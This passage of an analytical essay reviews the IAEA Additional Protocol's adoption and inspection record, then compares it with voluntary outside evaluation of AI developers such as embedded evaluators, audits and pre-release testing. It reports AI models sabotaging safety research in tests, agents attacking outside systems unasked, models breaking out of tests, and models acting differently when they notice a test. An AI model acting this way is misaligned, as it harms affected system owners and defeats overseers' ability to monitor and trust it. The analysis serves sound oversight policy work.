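| April 2012 | 115 | 8 |
| March 2023 | 141 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | 144 | 1.3 |
| June 2026 | 146 | 2 |

The total of 146 includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are narrower, so 140 countries have accepted the full version.

Growth was fastest around 2010 largely because many governments had already decided to join. In March 2009, 36 NPT members had signed a protocol or had the Board's approval for one, but had not brought it into force. The dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) show that 52 new protocols came into force between April 2009 and the end of 2024, excluding countries that acceded to the EU's protocol and Britain's replacement for its earlier one. The Board had approved 33 of the 52 before April 2009. Once most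 of that backlog had cleared, growth slowed. Since the start of 2019 only 12 more countries have joined, none of which runs a power reactor. Nine are in Africa, and the others are Bolivia, Timor-Leste, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

### Which countries are in and which are out

The table counts UN members and the Holy See. It puts Russia and Cyprus in Europe, and Türkiye and the Caucasus in Asia.

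| Region | Protocol in force | Countries | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 43 | 45 | Belarus |
| Africa | 46 | 54 | Algeria, Egypt |
| Americas | 23 | 35 | Argentina, Brazil, Venezuela |
| Asia | 28 | 46 | Iran, Israel, Malaysia, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| Pacific | 6 | 14 | Mostly small island states |

The Pacific has the lowest share of states with a protocol in force, but there is almost nothing nuclear there outside Australia. The Middle East is a more serious gap. Only five of the 14 countries from Egypt to Iran, including the Arabian Peninsula, have a protocol in force: Bahrain, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait and the UAE.

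Most countries with large civil nuclear programmes have an Additional Protocol in force. Of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, only Argentina, Belarus, Brazil and Iran run power reactors without one.

A large share of the countries with an Additional Protocol have very little to inspect. In June 2025, 183 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 99 of them also had a small quantities protocol. The other 84 had more substantial nuclear activities. Since 138 countries had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, at least 54 of them must also have had a small quantities protocol.

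Some countries outside the Additional Protocol have barely begun ordinary inspections. At the end of 2024, 45 of the countries where the IAEA applied comprehensive safeguards had no Additional Protocol. The IAEA could confirm for 31 of them that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. It could draw no conclusion for the other 14 because they still had the original version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends the IAEA's right to inspect.

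### The six large holdouts of 2009

In March 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues found only six non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force.

| Country | Position in March 2009 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | The Board had approved a text in 2004 | Signed in February 2018, but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024 |
| Argentina | No text | No change |
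| Brazil | No text | No change |
| Egypt | No text | No change |
| Iran | Had signed in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2006 | Applied it again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it |
| Mexico | Had signed in 2004 | In force since March 2011 |

Only Mexico has joined. This was significant because Mexico has power reactors and, as Hibbs notes, had objected at international meetings to extra inspection burdens, but it had signed seven years before joining. The three governments that had taken no formal step by 2009 still have not taken one.

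Hibbs recommended signing up the willing small countries first and then putting diplomatic pressure on the few that remained. He thought some of those might not join until they had new leaders. Since he wrote, 31 more countries have joined. Brazil and Egypt have each changed presidents more than once, but neither country has joined. Isolation doesn't seem to have hurt them much, and the draft text at the 2026 NPT Review Conference shifted towards their position.

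### Why some governments sign and then wait

Thirty-four countries brought their protocols into force on the day they signed. Indonesia and South Africa were among them, so even countries with real nuclear programmes can do it quickly. But Thailand and the Philippines each took about 12 years, and Benin took 14. Namibia, a major uranium producer, signed in March 2000, a day after the Board approved its text, but took almost 12 years to bring the protocol into force. Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia signed in 2005 and had still not brought theirs into force by the end of 2024.

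Much of the delay is probably legal work. A government has to collect information from private firms and universities and let inspectors into places that no nuclear regulator has visited, and many governments need new laws to do either. The best evidence on the preparations is Rockwood (2018), *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, a survey of Euratom and 20 countries that have protocols. Respondents often said it was difficult to have laws and regulations ready in time. Some also struggled to trace uranium from mines that had closed long ago, or material that the IAEA had once exempted from safeguards. Retired staff were very useful for this.

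EU countries had to wait for one another to ratify. Sweden ratified in 2000, but its protocol took effect only in April 2004, once every EU member and the European Commission had ratified. Timor-Leste signed its protocol in 2009 but had no safeguards agreement in force for it to supplement. It brought both into force on the same day in 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

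A long delay is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Iran's parliament used ratification as leverage, but nothing similar was at stake in Benin's 14-year delay.

### Why governments join

Membership of the European Union comes closest to determining by itself whether a state has the protocol. All 27 members have it in force, 14 of them since the same day in April 2004. The other 13 joined the EU later and then acceded to its protocol. All nine official candidates for membership also have protocols. But some of the newer members had signed their own protocols before acceding to the EU's, and most of these governments favoured strong inspections anyway. So the EU probably did more to complete coverage than to change governments' views.

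Reputation explains some cases that trade and the EU do not. Hibbs quotes the Australian safeguards official John Carlson as saying that governments want to know that their neighbours have no secret programme and to show that they have none either. If he is right, countries that had once pursued nuclear weapons should have been keen to join, and several were. South Africa's protocol took effect the day it signed. Libya signed less than three months after renouncing its weapons programme. Hibbs reports that even Argentine officials privately told foreign colleagues that Brazil's refusal troubled them, because the two countries' joint inspectorate does not carry out short-notice inspections.

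Reputation can also outweigh a government's public position. Hibbs lists Cuba among the countries that rejected further openness unless the nuclear-weapon states disarmed, yet Cuba has had a protocol in force since June 2004. Such objections were often made in the name of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, but 75 of its members had concluded protocols by 2012.

Nuclear suppliers can press countries that want to buy reactors or uranium to join the protocol, but they have little influence over countries that buy nothing nuclear. When Hibbs wrote, only Australia explicitly required the protocol for all nuclear trade, while the United States and a few others in effect required it for new agreements. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had planned to consider a general requirement. Opponents argued that governments pushed into joining would resent the protocol and fail to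 carry it out, which would discredit it. Hibbs answered that a protocol in force is as binding as a safeguards agreement and that the IAEA can report a breach of either to the Board. He is right about the law, but a reluctant government can slow inspectors considerably without clearly breaking the rules, as South Korea did when it postponed sampling in 2004.

The IAEA can offer fewer routine inspections. Rockwood reports that fifteen of the surveyed countries had moved to the lighter schedule of integrated safeguards. Thirteen of them reported less frequent inspections, with overall cuts ranging from just under 10% to almost 70%. One reported an increase, and one could not separate the effect from other changes. Euratom's data show average reductions of 37–40% between 2004 and 2017 in all but three of the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states.

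A reduction in inspections is useful to a country with a large programme. If inspectors came 50 times a year, a 40% cut would leave 30 visits. Complementary access might add three, so operators would host 33 visits instead of 50. A country that receives one visit a year has almost nothing to gain from such a cut. In two EU countries with little or no nuclear activity, inspections doubled, from one to two in one and from two to four in the other.

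The saving also comes late. The surveyed countries that had received the broader conclusion waited 3.5 years for it on average, and most then waited another one to three years for integrated safeguards. The EU figures are a before-and-after comparison, so they also reflect anything else that changed over those 13 years, such as reactors closing. Brazil and Argentina could expect real savings but have turned them down. Fewer inspections seem more like a benefit for countries that were joining anyway than a reason to join.

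Joining takes little work for countries with little to declare. Most of Rockwood's respondents spent between a few hours and a month of staff time a year answering the IAEA's questions, though a few needed the equivalent of one or two full-time employees. Some found very simple solutions to practical problems. One country with remote sites and poor transport lets a local official, such as a sheriff, escort the inspectors when its own staff cannot get there within 24 hours.

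Joining places little burden on a government with no nuclear industry, but such a government also has little reason to spend parliamentary time on a nuclear agreement, which may be why most Pacific island states have not joined. From 2010 the IAEA concentrated on such countries and found that some governments had no objection to the protocol but knew little about it. In the year to June 2025, its staff visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. Guinea joined the following year, the only one of the five to do so. This is weak evidence, but an offer of help seems more likely to work with small countries than pressure or rewards.

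### How little statistical evidence there is

There seems to be no published statistical study of which states ratify the Additional Protocol. The nearest is Karlas's *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, which covers the ratification of five major treaties between 1963 and 2018. Karlas notes that earlier research on this question dealt only with the NPT.

Karlas uses survival analysis to estimate how likely a state that has not yet ratified the Additional Protocol is to do so at any given time. The method can also use data on states that still have not ratified, so the slowest cases are not left out.

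His model predicts that states that have or want the weapon in question will delay ratification. States will ratify faster if they support multilateral agreements, if they are allied with a major power that backs the treaty, or if most of their neighbours have ratified. Less obviously, the model also predicts that an insecure environment speeds up ratification.

The regional pattern of membership fits the prediction about neighbours, since most African states have joined the protocol and most Middle Eastern states have not. It fits the prediction about insecurity much less well, because the Middle East is not a secure region. But the pattern alone does not test either prediction. Neighbours may make the same choice because they copy one another, or because the same problem affects them all, as Israel's position outside the NPT affects the Arab states. Unlike most of these treaties, the protocol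 brings in inspectors, so findings about those treaties might not apply to it.

Gibbons (2022), in *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*, compares how Japan, Indonesia and Egypt responded to American efforts to promote the protocol. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a review of the book in which the chapter appears, the cases differ in how closely each country is tied to the US-led international order. Japan and Indonesia joined in 1999, while Egypt refused. Yet Indonesia, a leading non-aligned country, brought its protocol into force 11 weeks before Japan, an American ally. Japan may have had more legal preparation to do. Case studies can show how a government reached its decision, but three are too few to show how much American pressure mattered across 140 countries.

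### What inspectors have done with their access

The published totals for IAEA fieldwork do not separate complementary access from ordinary inspections. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, took nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

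In Rockwood's survey, three countries reported fewer than one request for complementary access a year, 13 reported between one and four, and one reported 25 or 26. Euratom gave the same figure for the EU. Even at the top of every range, these add up to just over 100 visits a year. The survey left out many countries, but complementary access appears to be a small part of the IAEA's fieldwork.

Most of these visits were also fairly routine. In the EU, 86% of them were to places on declared nuclear sites, and inspectors used the two-hour notice rule for only 17% of those. Respondents said inspectors mostly came to confirm the absence of undeclared activities, and very rarely because of a question or inconsistency. Only one country and Euratom reported any request to visit a place the state had not declared.

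Reluctant governments worry most about the IAEA's power to go to undeclared places, but the IAEA hardly uses it in cooperative countries. The IAEA may rarely have grounds for suspicion there, or it may be too cautious. The power may also work mainly as a threat, as it seems to have done with South Korea's laser laboratory. The number of visits alone does not show which explanation is right.

Questions to governments follow a similar pattern. One country received about 50 in the first year of its protocol. After the first year or two, most countries received four or fewer a year. Euratom counted 125 between 2004 and the time of the survey, or roughly ten a year for all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states together. There appears to be no public count of how many questions led to something a state should have declared. Many were probably routine, because governments found it hard to decide where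 a nuclear site ends and which buildings belong to it.

The protocol also led some governments to look into their nuclear past. Hibbs writes that Canada and Sweden expected the IAEA to apply the protocol rigorously, so they disclosed old activities they had never reported. One of Rockwood's unnamed respondents, which fits the description of Sweden, had planned a nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s. It decided to research that history and attach it to its first declaration.

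More serious violations have mostly been discovered in other ways. Hibbs lists five countries that the IAEA found, after 1997, had not declared all their nuclear activities.

| Country | What came to light | Its protocol at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Undeclared material and small experiments, which the IAEA reported in 2005 | None |
| Iran | Enrichment and other undeclared work, from 2002 | None until it signed in December 2003 |
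| Libya | A weapons programme, which it renounced in December 2003 | None until it signed in March 2004 |
| South Korea | Enrichment and plutonium experiments, in 2004 | In force for six months |
| Syria | A secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | None |

Syria is the most recent case to become clearer. *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) reports that the new authorities gave inspectors information and access, and that the IAEA then confirmed its earlier assessment. The Assad government had been building a reactor at Deir Ezzor, similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon, and had hidden a plant that made the fuel and a place to store it. The new authorities also showed inspectors another site, which held large quantities of uranium. The IAEA had suspected the reactor for years but settled the matter only after the government changed. Syria still has no protocol, and the EU has urged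 it to conclude one.

Inspectors used the protocol to enter Iran's three undeclared sites. Those sites and South Korea are the main public cases in which the protocol helped to expose undeclared nuclear work.

### Seventy-five countries cleared and 63 waiting

For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries. It was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force, according to the European Union. The number of countries given the conclusion has barely changed in years. It was also 75 for 2024, and the IAEA's figures for 2018 imply about 70.

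Morocco first received the conclusion for 2024, 13 years after its protocol came into force. Rockwood's average of 3.5 years understates the usual wait because it leaves out the countries that were still waiting. Countries can also lose the conclusion through no fault of their own. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared.

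Lacking the conclusion does not make the 63 countries suspects. Four countries in Rockwood's survey had not received it, and three of those had little or no nuclear activity. In such countries, the delay more likely reflects missing information or low priority than a particular worry. But the IAEA cannot yet give its strongest assurance about any of the 63, so a protocol in force is only a step toward the benefit its supporters describe.

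### The selection problem

States that have joined the protocol have a much better record than those that haven't, but honest governments are also more likely to join. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 5 of 100 states are hiding a nuclear programme, and that only 20% of those 5 join, compared with 80% of the honest states.

| | Honest | Hiding a programme | Total | Share hiding |
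|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 76 | 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| Stayed out | 19 | 4 | 23 | 17% |

In this example, there is a 5% chance that a state is hiding something before it decides whether to join. The chance falls to 1.3% if it joins and rises to 17% if it stays out. Joining is therefore informative even before an inspector visits. Staying out is a reason to look more closely, but 19 of the 23 states that stay out are honest.

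Now suppose that inspectors are excellent and catch a hiding member 90% of the time. Each of the five hiding states has a 20% chance of joining, so its chance of joining and then being caught is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If the five cases are independent, the chance that inspectors catch nobody is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. Useless inspectors would certainly catch nobody. A clean record among members is therefore quite likely either way, and is if anything weak evidence against the inspectors, not proof that they are good at finding secret programmes.

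Detection still matters, because hiding states stay away only if they think inspectors might catch them. If everyone knew that the inspectors were useless, a hiding state could join as readily as an honest one. With 80% of both groups joining, 4 of the 80 members would be hiding something. That is 5%, the same as before, so joining would not be evidence that a state was honest. If hiding states do avoid the protocol, then, they probably fear that inspectors would catch them.

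It is hard to say whether they do. Four of the five countries on Hibbs's list had no protocol when their secrets came out, but among five countries picked at random in those years, three or four would probably have had none either. In September 2002, just after the Natanz plant became public, only 27 states had a protocol in force or were applying one provisionally. In 2009 about half the world's countries still had no protocol.

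Some governments may also have stopped hiding things before they joined. Canada and Sweden corrected old omissions, and Libya gave up its weapons programme a few months before it signed. All three then count as honest members. The prospect of inspections seems to have influenced Canada and Sweden, but Libya had already decided for other reasons. A comparison of members with non-members cannot separate the effect of expected inspections from the effect of other reasons.

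A better test of detection would need a country that hid nuclear work while its protocol was in force and was later exposed in some other way, such as by a defector or a new government. Investigators could then check whether inspectors had noticed anything. No such case is publicly known among the protocol's members, and Syria's archives would not help because Syria never joined the protocol. South Korea comes closest, but its laboratory disclosed the work before inspectors had a chance to find the enriched uranium.

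## Voluntary outside access to AI developers: what the nuclear record supports

Outsiders who want to know what AI companies are building mostly need the companies' permission, much as inspectors do in a country that has not joined the Additional Protocol. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model if the developer has supplied insufficient information, a condition close to the IAEA's ground for a special inspection. American federal law grants no comparable power, so the leading American companies decide whom to admit.

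### Testing before release

The oldest arrangement is for a company to give a government access to a model shortly before launch. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models this way. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe one set of tests, in which four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. One was an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The institute could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A government that tests by consent chooses its own staff and methods, but it sees only what each company is willing to show.

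In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with their developers. Under a framework that followed a presidential order of June 2026, companies can choose to submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). A requirement set by executive order can end as quickly as a company's promise. President Biden's 2023 order had required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

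Testing a finished model resembles a routine inspection under the 1971 agreement, because the testers examine one declared item and learn little about the rest of the site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what they can miss. Staff may use a model inside the company long before customers do, and it could cause serious harm there. Safety also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that checks on a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development.

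### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It calls for four layers at each company: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

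The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts in December may also spend the first month without minimum standards to audit against.

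Each company hires its own auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, though Desai has an interest in the answer because he runs a firm that sells AI assurance. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, so a company that sets modest controls could receive a good report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much deeper access. It committed the company to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: embedded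 evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

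OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company announced narrower pilots with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read selected safety tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request to see more. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

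Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms fail to keep Altman's promise. That seems right, although the promise may have helped to produce the pilots.

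| Arrangement | What outsiders may see | Who chooses them | Can the company withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | A model, sometimes with its full written reasoning | The government chooses the testers | Yes |
| White House accord | Evidence on whether safety controls work | The company | Yes, because the accord has no legal force |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic | Yes, because no law requires the arrangement |
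| Pilots at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI | The pilots run for a fixed time, and more access needs OpenAI's consent |
| Amodei's proposed law | What an employee could see | The final law would have to settle this | No, once the law was in force |

The OpenAI pilots resemble one-time visits that a government can offer inspectors without having to offer more. METR's position at Anthropic is more like provisional application, under which Iran twice granted wider access and later ended it. Only a law like the one Amodei proposes would resemble a protocol in force, which binds a government even if it changes its mind.

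### A full declaration

The expanded declaration is probably the protocol's best feature for AI developers to copy. A company that had signed a complete list of its models could no longer keep one secret just by not mentioning it.

Anthropic already publishes risk reports, and outside reviewers have shown that they can check and dispute the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, which few other critics could have used.

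A review like this can test whether a report is correct, but to test whether it is complete, evaluators would need a list of every large training run and every advanced model, including models that only employees use. OpenAI's pilots cover parts of its work that the company and its assessors have agreed on. METR's first assessment there, for example, covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. That run is a sensible place to start, but it will not show METR what happened in the other runs.

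A company's safety staff might use a compulsory list of projects to get an awkward one disclosed, as South Korea's declaration did with the laser experiments. But the Korean scientists also had reason to fear that swipe samples would expose the experiments, and a declaration that nobody could disprove would probably be much less effective.

### Questions and short notice

Under the protocol, IAEA staff decide whether a declaration contains an inconsistency, and the state must then help resolve it. OpenAI, by contrast, decides for itself whether an assessor's question justifies more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publicity gives a company more reason not to refuse, but it does not produce the missing evidence. North Korea's refusal in 1993 was public, and inspectors never got their samples.

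The pilots also limit the sources evaluators can use. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The protocol's negotiators refused to limit the IAEA's sources in this way, and evaluators need tips from worried engineers as much as the IAEA does.

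In one respect, AI evaluators could have better access than nuclear inspectors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as able to speak directly to employees, whereas the protocol gives inspectors no right to interview anyone.

Short-notice inspection is less useful for AI than for nuclear plants, because someone can delete a file in seconds. Evaluators who already work on the premises don't have to announce a visit, but they do need to know whether the records are genuine. The closest nuclear precedent for protecting those records is the seal or the camera. A company could send its training logs to a store where its own staff can add entries but cannot change or delete them, and evaluators could read them there weeks later.

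### Protecting secrets

Managed access has the most obvious counterpart in current practice, because companies already negotiate over what evaluators can see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals and list much of what was missing.

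A review that METR published two weeks earlier had formally worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Evaluators who see more will usually have to leave more out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

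Nuclear inspectors also keep secrets, but the IAEA can report a serious problem to its Board of 35 governments. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but this is still rather like sending an inspection report to the inspected country's own parliament. Companies could follow the IAEA model more closely by letting a government institute read the full reports.

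They also need rules about what evaluators can examine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model miss problems they could find with access to its internal workings and training records. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) applies a similar argument to deception. Under its settlement with the IAEA, Brazil kept its centrifuges covered but showed inspectors more of the pipes. This suggests a way to give AI evaluators deeper access without revealing a model's design. They could run their measurements on the company's computers and take away only the results.

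According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix a problem before they publish. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But a fixed limit on that time would help, because the protocol sets no deadline for a state's explanation and governments have used similar gaps to stall.

### Lighter checks and supplier conditions

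The IAEA rewards a country that receives a favourable finding with fewer routine inspections. This would be hard to copy for AI companies soon, because they face so few compulsory checks that there is little to reduce. A favourable finding about AI also goes out of date quickly. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, and a newer model trained differently might need a fresh assessment. Lighter checks could still work for minor updates, or for paperwork on controls that had performed well for several years.

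Supplier conditions look more promising. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which a developer must buy, rent or design. A chip maker or cloud company could refuse large orders from developers that have no outside evaluator, and a government could write the same condition into its contracts. Nvidia, a major chip supplier, has already signed the accord as a company that will hire an auditor itself.

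The nuclear cases give reasons for caution about making supply conditional on outside access. Saudi Arabia got an agreement without the protocol partly because other suppliers were available. An AI developer could likewise buy chips from another supplier, and Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, depends less on an outside supplier's approval. Governments would probably have to apply the condition to every large supplier at once.

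A cloud company's access could also have the same weakness as the US–Saudi agreement, under which the extra inspections cover only joint projects. The company would know only about the work done in its own data centres. The UAE is the better model, because supplier pressure there helped to bring about an agreement with an independent inspectorate that remains in force after the sale.

### An invented company

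A developer that accepted these features might start with a declaration like this.

| Subject | What the company declares | How evaluators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model above an agreed size, including those only staff use | Compare the list with the models that employees can open |
| Training | Dates, purpose and computing time of each large run | Compare with the logs of the software that assigns work to chips |
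| Computing sites | Number of chips at each site, owned or rented | Compare with purchases, rental bills and electricity use |
| Safety tests | All results, including failures | Repeat a selection |
| Incidents | Every case in which a model got around its restrictions | Compare with monitoring alerts and reports from outside |
| Plans | Large runs expected in the next year | Compare with orders for chips |

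The evaluators can then do a rough version of nuclear accounting. This company has 100,000 chips, or 216 million chip-hours over a 90-day quarter. It declares 110 million for training and experiments, 60 million for serving customers, and 21.6 million for idle time and repairs. That leaves 24.4 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equivalent to about 11,300 chips running nonstop all quarter.

The evaluators ask in writing where the time went. The company answers that hardware faults spoiled several runs, so its engineers restarted them. This is plausible, but the evaluators are already in the building and ask to see the logs within two hours. The company worries that the job names would reveal its research ideas, so it replaces the names with codes. The evaluators then choose which of the unexplained jobs to look into.

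Failed runs account for 18 million chip-hours. The other 6.4 million went to further training of a coding model that only employees use. The team had not declared the model because no customer would see it. The company adds it to its declaration, and the evaluators test it and read the monitoring records from its use.

If the company had refused to show the logs, evaluators with terms like Transluce's could have published the refusal. Under an arrangement closer to the protocol, they could have taken the dispute to an outside body with the power to order access. Neither step would have revealed a run on chips rented under another firm's name. The evaluators would need records from cloud suppliers to find such a run.

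### No treaty duty and no standing inspectorate

Voluntary access to AI developers lacks the existing legal duties and experienced inspectorate that the Additional Protocol built on. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Financial ties make it difficult for evaluators to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Transluce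 takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

An even larger difference is that a company can choose a different evaluator next time, whereas a state can reject an individual IAEA inspector but cannot replace the IAEA. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR's six people at Anthropic have only the rights the company has agreed to.

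In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should withstand deception. The scale would at least let readers see how little a short pilot can establish, but it would not create an inspectorate able to carry out the highest-level checks at every company.

### Fewer physical traces

IAEA inspectors have found particles from nuclear work that ended at least 15 years earlier. AI development leaves physical evidence too, such as chips, buildings and power lines, but an inspector cannot tell from these whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar ambiguity by tracking uranium. The nearest AI counterpart is computing time, but a developer that finds a more efficient method can do more with less of it.

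Inspectors can easily miss bomb design because it leaves no uranium to find. Most AI work is similarly easy to miss, and a safety inspectorate for AI would have to concentrate on it.

Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker argued that governments could reduce the problems of checking large-scale AI development to a level they had managed in nuclear arms control, but only with substantial preparation. They would need secure ways to check what chips had done without exposing private data, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly. Ben Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thought that many agreements could be verifiable. Both studies concern treaties between states, so they support the technical side of the comparison more than they support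 relying on companies' consent.

AI systems that act on the internet do leave some evidence with outsiders. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission. The owners of those systems may have their own logs, which a developer cannot quietly delete. Such logs help with models that misbehave in public, but a model that misleads its own developer's staff may leave evidence only on the developer's computers.

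### Companies instead of states

The protocol depends on consent because no authority stands above sovereign states, whereas companies are subject to governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Nuclear history gives little reason to keep access voluntary where a legislature can require it, though it does not settle what Congress should do. Voluntary pilots are more useful for working out what a law should say.

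A law in one country would not bind developers in another, so governments would have to agree on inspections between themselves. That would make the nuclear comparison much closer. Governments would also be tempted to shield companies they consider important to national security.

Companies are less stable than states in some ways. They can merge, go bankrupt or lose most of a research team to a rival. Their commitments may not survive a change of owner, whereas a protocol still binds a state after an election. But employees can leave a company more easily than officials can leave a secret weapons programme, and some may then talk about what they saw.

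### Who stays outside

The five nuclear-weapon states chose how much of the protocol to accept, so the countries with the most dangerous programmes have the weakest inspections. The AI accord has a better start because several of the most capable developers have signed it. However, no Chinese company has signed, and neither have Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers.

A company that has joined can also keep exemptions for some of its models. OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. These often include a company's newest and strongest systems, and Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators starts from the risk that such systems pose before release. The committee of the OpenAI Foundation will see the results, so the exemption restricts publication but not the assessment itself. Competitors and other governments will still have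 to rely on the company's own account of the models they have most reason to worry about.

As with the protocol, a clean record among volunteers would be hard to interpret, because cautious developers are more likely to invite evaluators.

### Models that notice a test

A government may lie about its uranium, but the uranium behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is measuring it. An AI model, however, may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in real use, even if its developer is honest. Souly and colleagues therefore examined whether models could tell tests from real use, and whether they tended to try.

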